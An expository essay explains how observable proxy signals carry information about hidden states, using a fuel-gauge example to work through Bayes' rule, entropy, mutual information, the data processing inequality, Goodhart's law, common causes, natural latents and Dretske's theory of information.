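# How proxy signals come to track hidden states, and when optimisation breaks the link

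## Signals, hidden states and the measurement of information

A proxy signal is something people can observe and use in place of something they cannot. A doctor uses a blood test to assess an organ, and an examiner uses a written paper to assess what a student knows. Research on proxy signals asks how an observable event comes to carry information about an unobservable state, and why the link often weakens once people select, reward or train on the signal. Engineers, philosophers, biologists, statisticians and economists have each worked on parts of this, mostly in their own vocabularies. Much of what they share is a small piece of mathematics that Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for the people who built telephone and telegraph systems.

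A *hidden state*, X, is a fact or quantity that the user of a signal cannot observe directly, such as the amount of fuel in a car's tank. A *signal*, S, is an observable event or state from which the user can learn about X, such as the position of the needle on the fuel gauge. A signal becomes a *proxy* when somebody uses it to choose, reward or train in place of its *target*, the hidden quantity it should stand for. The needle is only a signal to a driver who glances at it, but it becomes a proxy when a car-hire firm pays its staff a bonus for every car whose needle points to full. Where both are quantities, U is the proxy, V the target and U − V the *error*, so a gauge that reads 34 litres when the tank holds 30 has an error of 4 litres.

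For simplicity, suppose the tank is either full or empty, with equal probability, and the gauge reads correctly nine times in ten in either case.

### What one reading does to a probability

The nine in ten is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. Here it is the probability of the reading given the state: P(S = "full" | X = full) = 0.9. The driver wants the reverse, the probability of the state given the reading, and the two numbers need not agree. Bayes' rule connects them:

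P(X = full | S) / P(X = empty | S) = [P(X = full) / P(X = empty)] × [P(S | X = full) / P(S | X = empty)]

The odds after the reading equal the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the signal is under one hypothesis than under another. For a reading of "full", the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Suppose the gauge is as reliable as before, but the driver filled up recently and is already 90% sure that the tank is full. If the needle points to empty, the odds of a full tank fall by a factor of nine, from 9:1 to 1:1, so the driver now considers full and empty equally likely.

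A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What is Evidence?* gives the example of a machine that beeps for both winning and losing lottery numbers. An event is evidence about a target only if it happens differently in different states of that target. *Tracking*, as used below, is a slightly stronger condition. A signal tracks a hidden state if it varies with that state and would have differed had the state differed. A thermometer tracks the temperature of the room it hangs in, but not that of the room next door, even if both rooms are at 72°F.

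### Counting in bits

The likelihood ratio belongs to one reading and one pair of hypotheses. Rating the gauge as a whole takes an average, and Shannon supplied one. He set meaning aside at the start, as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". What mattered to him was that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages, and that the receiver does not know in advance which. His measure of that uncertainty is *entropy*:

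H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible states, and entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when one state is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A fair coin and our tank each have one bit of entropy.

After a reading, whichever it is, the driver faces a 90/10 split. The entropy of that is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Averaged over the readings, this leftover uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(X|S). *Mutual information* is the average reduction:

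I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

That figure seems low for a gauge that is right nine times in ten, but Shannon's example of a noisy line shows why accuracy overstates information. The line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, of which 1% arrive wrong. It transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know *which* digits are wrong. Shannon then considered noise so strong that the received digits had nothing to do with the sent ones. Half would still be right by chance, as they would be if the receiver tossed a coin, so counting correct digits would credit the line with 500 bits a second when it transmits none. Similarly, a gauge whose needle moves at random between two readings is right half the time but carries no information.

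Shannon also showed that the missing part is the amount of extra information needed to correct the errors. An observer who sees both the tank and the needle could send the driver corrections, and over a long run of readings would need a minimum of about 0.47 bits per reading to remove nearly all the errors.

The same reasoning applies when there are more than two states. For two quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* derives I = ½ log₂ [1/(1 − ρ²)], where ρ is the correlation between them. By this formula, a gauge marked in litres carries about 1.2 bits of information about the true level if its reading has a correlation of 0.9 with that level.

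Averages hide what a single reading does, and the fall in entropy is a poor guide to that. Go back to the driver who was 90% sure of a full tank. Before looking, this driver had 0.47 bits of uncertainty. After seeing "empty" the driver has a full bit. The reading has *raised* the uncertainty, though nothing else the gauge could have shown would have changed the driver's mind so much. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, captures the change of mind. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

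D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Q holds the probabilities before the reading and P the probabilities after it. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. For this driver, a reading of "empty" gives 0.74 bits and "full" only 0.10. Weighting each by how often it occurs (18% and 82%) gives 0.21 bits, which is the mutual information between tank and gauge for somebody who starts out 90% sure, compared with 0.53 bits for somebody who starts with no idea. This is why Yudkowsky adds that mutual information is relative to one's current uncertainty.

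KL divergence depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Changing the probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.53 bits, and changing them back gives 0.74. *Signals*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), builds on Kullback's work and defines the information in a signal as how much the signal changes probabilities. Mutual information is also a KL divergence. It compares the joint probabilities of tank and needle with what they would be if the two were independent, so it is zero exactly when tank and needle are independent.

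### Copies of the gauge

Suppose the car has a second display, for the back seat, which copies the first gauge correctly nine times in ten and has no other connection to the tank. It agrees with the tank when both steps go right (probability 0.81) or when both go wrong and the mistakes cancel (0.01), so it is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits about the tank. A third display copying the second in the same way would carry about 0.20 bits.

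The general result is the *data processing inequality*. If T depends on X only by way of S, then

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;S)

Copying, filtering, averaging or otherwise processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The proof is short. Split the information that both displays together carry about the tank in two ways:

I(X;S) + I(X;T|S) = I(X;T) + I(X;S|T)

Someone who has already read the first gauge learns nothing further about the tank from its copy, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. Xie adds, in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, that equality holds exactly when this last term is also zero. In that case the copy keeps all the information the original had about the source, even if the copy replaces the needle with a green light and a red light.

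The MIT notes give a tighter limit for noisy copying. A copier that errs with probability δ passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information it receives about the source. At δ = 0.1 the limit is 64%, or 0.34 bits of the original 0.53, and the back-seat display passes on slightly less than that.

A second gauge with its own float in the tank adds information that a copy of the first gauge does not. Two gauges that are each right 90% of the time and err independently together carry about 0.74 bits of information on the tank's state. The first gauge and its copy carry 0.53 bits, the same as the first gauge alone. Agreement between two gauges is therefore extra evidence only if the second is not just a copy of the first.

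The inequality allows channels to create information in Shannon's sense, which they do whenever one input can lead to several outputs. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes both processes: information is destroyed when several messages converge on one, and generated when one message diverges into several. But none of the generated information is about anything earlier in the chain. The jitter of the back-seat display, for example, adds information, but none of it is about fuel.

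A more serious qualification is that Shannon's quantities assume a reader with unlimited computing power, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Imagine a dashboard that shows the reading only in a code that would take a century of computing to break. By Shannon's accounting, the dashboard already contains all the information and deciphering adds none, but the driver can't use the reading until it is deciphered. The paper also gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and its own practice, without any human games to learn from. By the classical measures it has learned next to nothing, which Finzi and colleagues reasonably take as a fault in the measures for this purpose. They propose another measure, of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The inequality still limits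 what any reader could extract, but it does not determine how much a particular reader will get.

### Symmetry, truth, purpose and cause

Shannon wrote the rate of transmission in equivalent forms, one of which is

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S)

where H(X,S) is the entropy of tank and needle taken together. Swap X and S and nothing changes. The tank carries 0.53 bits about the needle, just as the needle does about the tank. The chain from tank to gauge to copy is no better at showing direction, since the same probabilities fit the chain in reverse. Yet the ordinary idea of a signal is lopsided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to make the contrast: the call carries information about a snake, and nobody would say that the snake carries information about the call.

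The amount of information also doesn't depend on whether the signal is true. If the wires are crossed so that the gauge is wrong nine times in ten, it still carries 0.53 bits. A gauge that is always wrong carries a full bit, more than the good one. A driver who knows about the wiring can read it perfectly, but one who doesn't will run out of petrol. Skyrms describes the same thing in a sender and a receiver with a common interest. Their signals can carry the maximum information about both the state and what the receiver will do, even though the receiver does the wrong thing every time.

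Mutual information also doesn't depend on a signal's purpose. A damp patch under a car carries information about the fuel tank, though nobody put it there to inform anyone, and by this standard almost every physical system carries information about many others. Mutual information is also an average over readings, so it doesn't specify what any single reading means. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, remarks that there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. His own theory sets a much stricter test for what information a single signal carries.

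Some philosophers have tried to add the missing parts. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, find a tension between Skyrms's talk of signalling networks and his formal measure, and they treat the networks as causal graphs instead. Others add biological function. These additions matter a great deal for a theory of meaning, but leaving them out is useful when the aim is measurement. Harms (2009), in *Information Theory*, proposes mutual information as a measure of how efficiently a system tracks the world, because mutual information does not depend on the payoffs that drive the system's evolution.

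### Three kinds of pressure on a proxy

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to get a high reading. Goodhart's law covers the other case, in which a measure becomes a target and tends to stop being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Sorting cases by what people do to the proxy gives three kinds of pressure.

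One form of optimisation selects cases by their score. Suppose a customer chooses the car with the highest fuel gauge reading from a row of fifty hire cars. The choice changes neither the gauges nor the fuel, but the highest readings come disproportionately from gauges that read too high, so the chosen car will tend to hold less fuel than its gauge shows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation this way, by keeping only the cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold and then raising the threshold. The regressional and extremal mechanisms fall into this category.

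The hire firm's staff, whose bonus depends on the fuel gauge reading, can raise it by adding petrol, which also raises the fuel level, or by bending the needle, which does not. A record of past readings and fuel levels, however long, does not show whether a given act will work like adding petrol or like bending the needle, because it contains only cases in which nobody interfered. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this causal mechanism, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but intervening on one may not change the other.

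Other people may choose a signal for its effect on whoever reads it. Someone selling a used car with a tank of fuel included in the price knows that buyers look at the gauge. The needle may be bent just as before, but now the seller bends it to influence buyers, and will bend it differently if they change their decision rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) states that once decisions depend on an observed behaviour, the probability of the outcome given that behaviour changes. Suppose sellers rig the needle in half of the empty cars. "Full" now appears on 55% of empty tanks instead of 10%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to about 1.6, but a buyer who doesn't know about the rigging will still multiply the odds of a full tank by 9.

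## How causes make one thing carry information about another

In a working fuel gauge, a float sinks as the fuel level drops, turning an arm that changes an electric current, which moves the needle. Mutual information measures how closely the fuel level and the needle's position vary together, but it doesn't describe the mechanism that connects them. Yudkowsky's *What is Evidence?* includes the causal connection in its definition of evidence, which is an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect" with whatever one wants to know about. "Entangled" here means that two things end up in correlated states because causes link them, not that they are entangled in the quantum sense.

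His main example is an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the lace in a pattern that depends on how the lace lies. Some of the light enters a walker's eye and triggers nerve impulses in the retina. The visual areas of the brain turn the impulses into a three-dimensional model, the brain recognises the model as an untied lace, and the walker believes the lace is untied. If the lace had been tied, each of these steps would have gone differently.

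The chain breaks if any step turns out the same in both cases. Light that bounces off the shoe and hits a rock leaves the rock much as it was, so nobody can learn about the lace by examining the rock. Photographic film changes with the pattern of light, which is why a photograph can serve as evidence. An eye whose retina ended up in the same state whatever light reached it would be blind. The chain can also continue past the walker's belief. If the walker honestly tells a friend about the lace over the phone, the friend has evidence about it too.

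Yudkowsky's lottery machine, which beeps for winning and losing numbers alike, also has a causal chain. Somebody enters a number, a circuit responds and a speaker sounds. The beep is good evidence that somebody entered a number, but no evidence that the number won. So a causal link between two things doesn't make one evidence about every feature of the other.

A reader's comment on *What is Evidence?* gives a subtler case. Two cards from a shuffled deck lie face down, and an all-powerful being has promised to put a monument on the moon if and only if they are the same colour. Swapping the right-hand card for one of the other colour would change whether the monument appears, so that card is one of the causes. Yet turning it over and finding it red leaves the probability of a monument at 25/51, and the same is true of the left-hand card. Each card alone carries zero bits about the monument,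 but the two together show whether there will be one, so anyone who looked for signals of the monument by testing one card at a time would find none.

Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky doesn't simply define evidence as an event that changes a probability. The reply was that this definition explains what evidence is but not how a camera or an eye comes to have any. Knowing the mechanism also has a practical use. A driver who knows that the fuel gauge relies on a float can work out that it may give a wrong reading on a steep hill before this ever happens.

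### Where correlations come from

With a fuel gauge, the hidden state causes the signal, so bending the needle adds no fuel. A signal can also cause the hidden state. A thermostat's evening setting signals how warm the house will be at midnight because the setting causes the warmth, so turning the dial changes the later temperature.

Two things can also be correlated when neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010) describes two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals, but usually at almost the same moment. Most people would suspect a shared source underground. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this suspicion precise in 1956. Suppose that two simultaneous events, A and B, occur together more often than chance would have it:

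P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

If neither causes the other, then according to Reichenbach there is an earlier event C, their common cause, for which

P(A | C) > P(A | not C) and P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

A common cause C makes each of two events, A and B, more probable. Once we know whether C happened, A and B are independent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, C *screens off* the correlation between them.

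Suppose the underground pressure is high 10% of the time, and each of the two geysers has a 90% chance of erupting when it is high and a 10% chance when it isn't. Each geyser then erupts 18% of the time. They erupt together 9% of the time, compared with about 3% if they were unrelated. A tourist who sees one erupt should therefore raise the probability that the other is erupting from 18% to 50%. A geologist with a pressure meter learns nothing more about the second geyser by watching the first, because at high pressure the second has a 90% chance of erupting whatever the first one does.

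Screening off also happens along a chain. For example, the driver's gauge screens off the back-seat display from the tank. Probabilities alone therefore cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause, but they can reveal a correlation that only looks causal. *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a theory in which one event causes a later one only if it raises the later event's probability and nothing earlier or simultaneous screens it off. By this test, an eruption at the first geyser does not cause a slightly later eruption at the second, because the pressure screens it off.

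A rough measurement of the common cause may not screen off the whole correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the principle to causes with many possible values, and says that each value should screen off A from B but that two broad groups of values may not. Suppose the pressure can be low, medium or high, but the geologist's meter shows only "low" or "not low". When it shows "not low", an eruption at the first geyser is still evidence that the pressure is high rather than medium, which makes an eruption at the second more probable. The geologist might mistake this remaining correlation for a direct link between the geysers.

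Reichenbach's principle matters for hidden states because it lets people infer unobserved, or even unobservable, causes from correlations among things they can observe. The best-known exception, quantum entanglement (the kind Yudkowsky sets aside), makes no difference to proxies such as fuel gauges. Measurements on entangled particles show correlations that no earlier common cause can screen off, unless influences travel faster than light or the cause also affects which measurements the experimenters choose.

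### Correlations made by selection

Selection can produce a correlation between two things that have no causal connection and no common cause. Suppose that 10% of cars have an empty tank and 10% have a flat battery, and that the two faults are independent. Cars with either fault won't start and all others will, so 19% of cars won't start. A mechanic who sees only those cars will find a flat battery in 53% of them. If one of them has fuel, its battery must be flat. If its tank is empty, that already explains the failure, and the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10%. Among cars that won't start, the state of the tank therefore carries about 0.75 bits of information about the battery, compared with none among all cars.

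With the geysers, learning the common cause removed a correlation, whereas here learning the common effect creates one. The same happens with the cards. Before anyone looks at the moon, knowing the colour of one card gives almost no information about the colour of the other. Once someone has seen the monument, they can determine the colour of either card from the colour of the other.

A mechanic who forgot how the cars reached the garage might conclude that fuel drains batteries. The correlation lasts only while the cars are selected in the same way. If the garage also starts taking in cars for their annual inspection, the fuel gauge becomes a much poorer guide to the battery, even though the gauges, tanks and batteries haven't changed. Similarly, if a university admits applicants for either high marks or sporting talent, its best athletes may have lower marks than its other students, even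 if marks and sporting talent are unrelated among applicants.

### What survives a long chain

Many signals pass through far more steps than the light from a shoelace does. Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, asks what information can survive such a journey, and takes as his model the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂ and so on, where each player hears only the player just before. The argument has four steps:

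1. By the data processing inequality, information about M₀ can never increase from one message to the next.
2. It can never fall below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit.
4. Close to that limit, each further step can lose almost nothing.

Any information that remains after many steps must therefore pass through each of them almost intact. Even a small constant rate of loss eventually removes almost all of it. If the row of fuel displays continues, with each copying the one before correctly nine times in ten, the tenth is right 55% of the time and carries about 0.008 bits about the tank, and the twentieth carries about 0.0001 bits.

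The theorem also describes the form that surviving information takes. A step conserves information perfectly only through a *deterministic constraint*, meaning that some function of one message always equals some function of the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

These functions must also capture all the information the messages contain about M₀. In the whispering game, if every player passed on exactly as many words as they heard, every message would be as long as the original, even if the words changed.

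Lang (2023), in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, gives a proof for messages with finitely many possible values. If M₁ and M₂ carry equal amounts of information about M₀, equality holds in the data processing inequality, so someone who has read either message learns nothing more about M₀ from the other. A reader of M₁ and a reader of M₂ must then assign the same probabilities to M₀, for every pair of messages that can occur. Defining f as that set of probabilities gives the constraint.

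Wentworth applies this to measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster's temperature is the original message, and successive layers of air pass it on. The distant air is cooler than the toaster, but anyone who knows how much cooler it should be can correct for the difference, so the cooling alone loses no information. Unpredictable air currents do lose information. Each layer has to surround the toaster completely to screen it off from everything outside, because information could otherwise get around the layer.

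The layers can also be moments in time. In a closed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules beyond recovery. Only quantities that stay constant, such as the energy, number of molecules and volume, remain useful for long-range prediction.

Copying a signal many times over is a way around the need for near-perfect steps. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Somebody cuts two new pieces to match it, with independent random errors of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, throw the old ones away, and carry on. Errors pile up in any single line of descent, so with σ at 1 cm, a string from the tenth round typically differs from the original by about 3.2 cm. The average of all 1,024 strings in that round does much better. After n rounds, the error of the average has standard deviation

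σ × √[(2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ]

which never exceeds σ, or 1 cm here, however long the copying goes on. Most of this error comes from the first few rounds, when there were only a few strings. Later errors are spread over so many strings that they nearly cancel. The average in one round almost equals the average in the next, and the gap shrinks as the strings multiply. The constraint that carries the information is thus deterministic only in the limit. Wentworth suspects that all constraints of this sort involve averaging over independent errors, but he has no proof.

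### How much the theorem proves

Lang also called the mathematics "pretty tautological" in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* headed "Uncharitable Summary". His complaint concerns the function f, which in the proof is just the probability distribution over M₀ given the current message. For any message, this distribution contains all the information the message carries about M₀. The remaining claim is that the distributions settle down over a long chain, or in other words that a chain cannot go on losing information for ever.

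Wentworth also hopes to explain why people summarise the world with quantities like temperature, volume or average length. Lang points out that the theorem doesn't produce such quantities or give a method for finding them in an unfamiliar system. The average length of the strings came from working through that particular case. Lang adds that the theorem keeps one target fixed and varies the signal. Finding a single summary of a nearby object that predicts many distant things requires a result in which the target varies.

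The complaint seems right about what the theorem shows, but the part about settling down does rule out a signal that fades at a steady rate and still arrives, which people might have expected.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) closed a gap in Wentworth's proof, which covered only information that had stopped falling altogether, by extending it to information that only approaches its limit. They also criticised what Wentworth and his readers had taken from the theorem. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they object that nothing in the theorem makes the surviving summary small, since a chain of perfect copies satisfies it with a "summary" as big as the original. They also warn against reading the constraint as holding more and more often along the chain, since it may hold exactly with probability zero at every step. For instance, the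 average lengths of the strings get closer and closer without ever being likely to match exactly.

Their main paper raises a problem with using infinite distance. The speed of a rotating gear is useful to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out all information about it over the distance to another galaxy. Most hidden states that people care about are also detectable only from nearby, so a theorem about the limit of infinite distance gives little information about them.

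Another objection is that whether anything is redundant depends on which variables one uses to describe the system. If two particles are always on the same side of some point, the position of either one reveals which side the other is on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in Chan, Lang and Jenner's example, these two numbers share no information.

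Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover finite distances and that he had been too quick to assume deterministic constraints are small. He did not accept the objection about variables, because he thought the local action of physical causes gives a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches rather than mixtures of distant ones. His critics answered that a centre of mass is a reasonable thing to describe.

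### Natural latents

The most developed repair so far drops the infinite chain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a *latent*, Λ, which is a variable that a model uses to explain them but that nobody observes directly. They call the latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. In other words, Λ screens them off from each other.
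- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. In the approximate version, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both at most some small number ε.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of molecules in one chunk gives almost no further information about the motion in a distant one.

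The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. The data processing inequality shows why. Let Λ be a mediator and R a variable that each part determines. R is a function of X₁, and X₂ is connected to X₁ only through Λ, so X₂ cannot carry more information about R than Λ does. But X₂ determines R, so Λ must as well.

So two people who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ can, at least in principle, translate between their concepts if one of them uses a natural latent. That latent is a function of whatever mediator the other person uses. Only natural latents guarantee this, because the other person could always use X₁ or X₂ itself as the mediator. A latent that is a function of every possible mediator must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

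The result holds for finite amounts of data and allows for error. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose unknown bias is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches will nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's true bias would leave no more than that.

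The same approach works for long chains. Suppose that over some finite number of steps, one component of a system almost certainly stays the same while the rest stops depending on where it started. The component that stays the same is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. This is close to the result the telephone theorem was meant to give, but it doesn't require an infinite number of steps, and it resolves the objection about the gear.

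Two parts of the world may have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The two conditions give a way to check a proposed summary, which the telephone theorem did not, but someone still has to propose it. The theorem on translation also assumes that both people divide the world into the same parts, so it doesn't settle the dispute about variables. Wentworth and Lorell announced a further result: whenever there is an approximate natural latent that keeps some randomness of its own even when the parts are known, there is also one that the parts nearly determine. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* withdraws the proof because of a fatal flaw and lists the problem as open.

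## When a signal carries the information that something is so

Mutual information rates a fuel gauge as a whole, but a driver who glances at the needle wants to learn a particular fact, such as that there is still petrol in the tank. Dretske tried to define what it takes for a single signal to carry a fact of this kind. Let "s is F" stand for any statement that an object s has a property F, and let k stand for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A signal then carries the information that s is F if and only if

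P(s is F | signal, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge's needle carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its position, there is certain to be petrol. The information must also be new to the driver. If the driver has just looked into the tank and seen petrol, the needle carries no information that there is any.

A receiver's knowledge can also add to the information a signal carries. Suppose a chess player hears that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. The player already knows that the knight could only be on that square or one other, because the opponent's own pieces block the rest of the squares it could have reached. For this player, the message also carries the information that the knight is on the other square. For someone without this knowledge, it carries only the information that the knight is not on the first.

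Information in this sense is always true. A needle that points to "full" above an empty tank does not carry false information that the tank is full, because on this view false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. When the gauge that is always wrong points to "full", the information it carries is that the tank is empty. (Beliefs and maps can be false, and Dretske gives them another sort of content, which depends on the information they were developed to carry.)

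A signal usually carries information about many facts at once. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too.

### Why the probability has to be 1

A threshold of 90% might seem more realistic than certainty, but Dretske gives three arguments against any threshold below 1.

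With a probability threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but not the information that s is both F and G. If the signal gives each a probability of 0.91, the probability of both together could be as low as 0.82, which is below the threshold.

Another argument is about copies. Dretske's *xerox principle* states that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9, B could have a probability of 0.91 given C, and A a probability of 0.91 given B, while the probability of A given C was only about 0.83. Each link would then meet the threshold, but the whole chain would not. The back-seat fuel display loses reliability in the same way, since each step is right 90% of the time and the whole chain only 82%. No such loss can build up when every probability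 is 1.

His last argument is about knowledge. If somebody draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability that it is red is 0.94, but a person who has been told only this doesn't know that it is red. Raising the threshold doesn't help. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, and its owner still doesn't know that it will lose. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery gives each ticket a probability of losing that is above the threshold.

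In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, Suppes rejects the first two arguments. People are rightly more doubtful of a conclusion that depends on many separate pieces of evidence, so he sees nothing wrong with two well-supported facts being less certain together than either is alone. He thinks the copying example shows a gradual "decay of information", which people expect and allow for whenever they copy anything. These replies seem right. The two arguments show that no threshold below 1 works neatly, which is a problem only for somebody who needs a threshold. The lottery argument is harder to dismiss, but it is about what people know, and a signal might carry information without being enough for knowledge.

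### Dependence and coincidence

The probability in the definition must reflect a lawful dependence, not just a count of past cases. Suppose that every time C phones D, A happens to be phoning B. According to Dretske, the ringing of D's phone still carries no information about A's calls, because the match is a coincidence.

He also gives the example of two rooms that both happen to be at 72°F, with a thermometer in one of them. The other room could cool to 60°F without changing the reading, so the thermometer carries no information about that room's temperature. If one heating system kept both rooms at the same temperature, the match would no longer be a coincidence, and a thermometer in either room could carry information about both.

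This requirement lets a signal carry information about one fact without carrying information about another that always accompanies it. If every sphere in a shop happens to be plastic, a customer's eyes can receive the information that an object is a sphere without receiving the information that it is plastic. But if a law of nature guarantees that anything with one property also has another, a signal can't carry the information that something has the first property without carrying the information that it has the second. For example, any signal that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen.

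In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino points out that Dretske's 1981 book gives a second definition, under which a law of nature or logic must make the signal impossible when the fact does not hold. Hardly any everyday signal meets this standard, because strict laws are rare outside physics. By 1988 Dretske required only that some condition, lawful or not, explain why the correlation between signal and fact persists.

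Such a condition may hold only locally. In an example from Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, footprints of a certain shape raise the probability that quail live in a forest by 94%. If the forest also had many pheasants, which leave the same prints, the increase might be only 54%. Anyone who relies on the prints therefore has to know whether the forest has many pheasants, just as the mechanic had to know how the cars came to the garage.

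### Noise and relevant alternatives

If a signal carries information only when it gives something a probability of 1, there may be almost no information. A common example is that the click of a Geiger counter carries the information that an alpha ray was emitted. Suppes objects that real counters always miss some particles and sometimes click without one, so no click makes an alpha ray certain. Dretske had also written that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replies that a century and a half of work on measurement error contradicts this. Some errors have no cause that anyone can find and fix, so the attendant could know at most the gauge's reading.

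Dretske's answer starts from how engineers calculate noise. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the wires, but engineers treat the condition of the spring and wires as fixed when they calculate how closely the reading follows the voltage. If engineers counted every logical possibility, everything would be noise. Dretske compares this with calling a refrigerator empty, which nobody could do if air molecules counted as things inside it.

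Dretske calls the fixed background the *channel conditions*, and the possibilities it excludes *irrelevant alternatives*, which are given a probability of zero when deciding what information a signal carries. Other alternatives stay relevant even when improbable. Suppose Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home this early. As long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility, someone who sees Jimmy come through the door does not get the information that it is Jimmy. Dretske admits that the choice of what to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or practical, but argues that ordinary talk about knowledge is too.

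This deals with freak breakdowns better than with everyday noise. Scarantino grants that a doorbell's wires are sound and that no demon is pressing the button. But children sometimes ring and run away, so a ring still doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door. The same applies to a gauge that is wrong one time in ten. Its errors are part of how it normally works, and a driver who classed them as irrelevant would be ignoring what limits the gauge's usefulness.

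### Information as a change in probability

Scarantino avoids the problem by having no threshold at all. On his account, a signal carries *incremental information* about a state if it changes the probability of that state relative to some background data:

P(state | signal, data) ≠ P(state | data)

The information is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state and negative if it lowers it. He separates this change from *overall support*, which is the probability of the state once the signal has arrived. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made the same distinction about scientific evidence, which can confirm a hypothesis by making it more probable or by leaving it highly probable. Dretske's definition combines the two by requiring the probability to rise to 1.

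As with the lottery machine's beep, frequent co-occurrence with a state isn't enough for a signal to carry information about it. If it rains on 70% of the days when a certain bird sings and on 70% of the other days (Stegmann's figures), the song carries no information about rain.

Skyrms describes the whole content of a signal as a list, or *vector*, with one entry for each possible state:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

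The driver was 90% sure of a full tank until the needle pointed to "empty", which made full and empty equally likely. The entry for "full" is log₂(0.5/0.9), or −0.85, and the entry for "empty" is log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.32. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is the KL divergence of 0.74 bits that measured the driver's change of mind. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that ruling out states is a special case. If a signal eliminates all but the second of four equally likely states, the vector is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩, and the signal's content can be put into words as "the second state holds".

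Scarantino finds two faults with the vector. Its entries don't identify the states they refer to, so signals about different things could have the same content, though labels would fix this. It also leaves out the final probabilities. An entry of 2.32 could mean that the probability of an empty tank has risen from 10% to 50%, or from 0.1% to 0.5%, and most drivers would look for a petrol station only in the first case.

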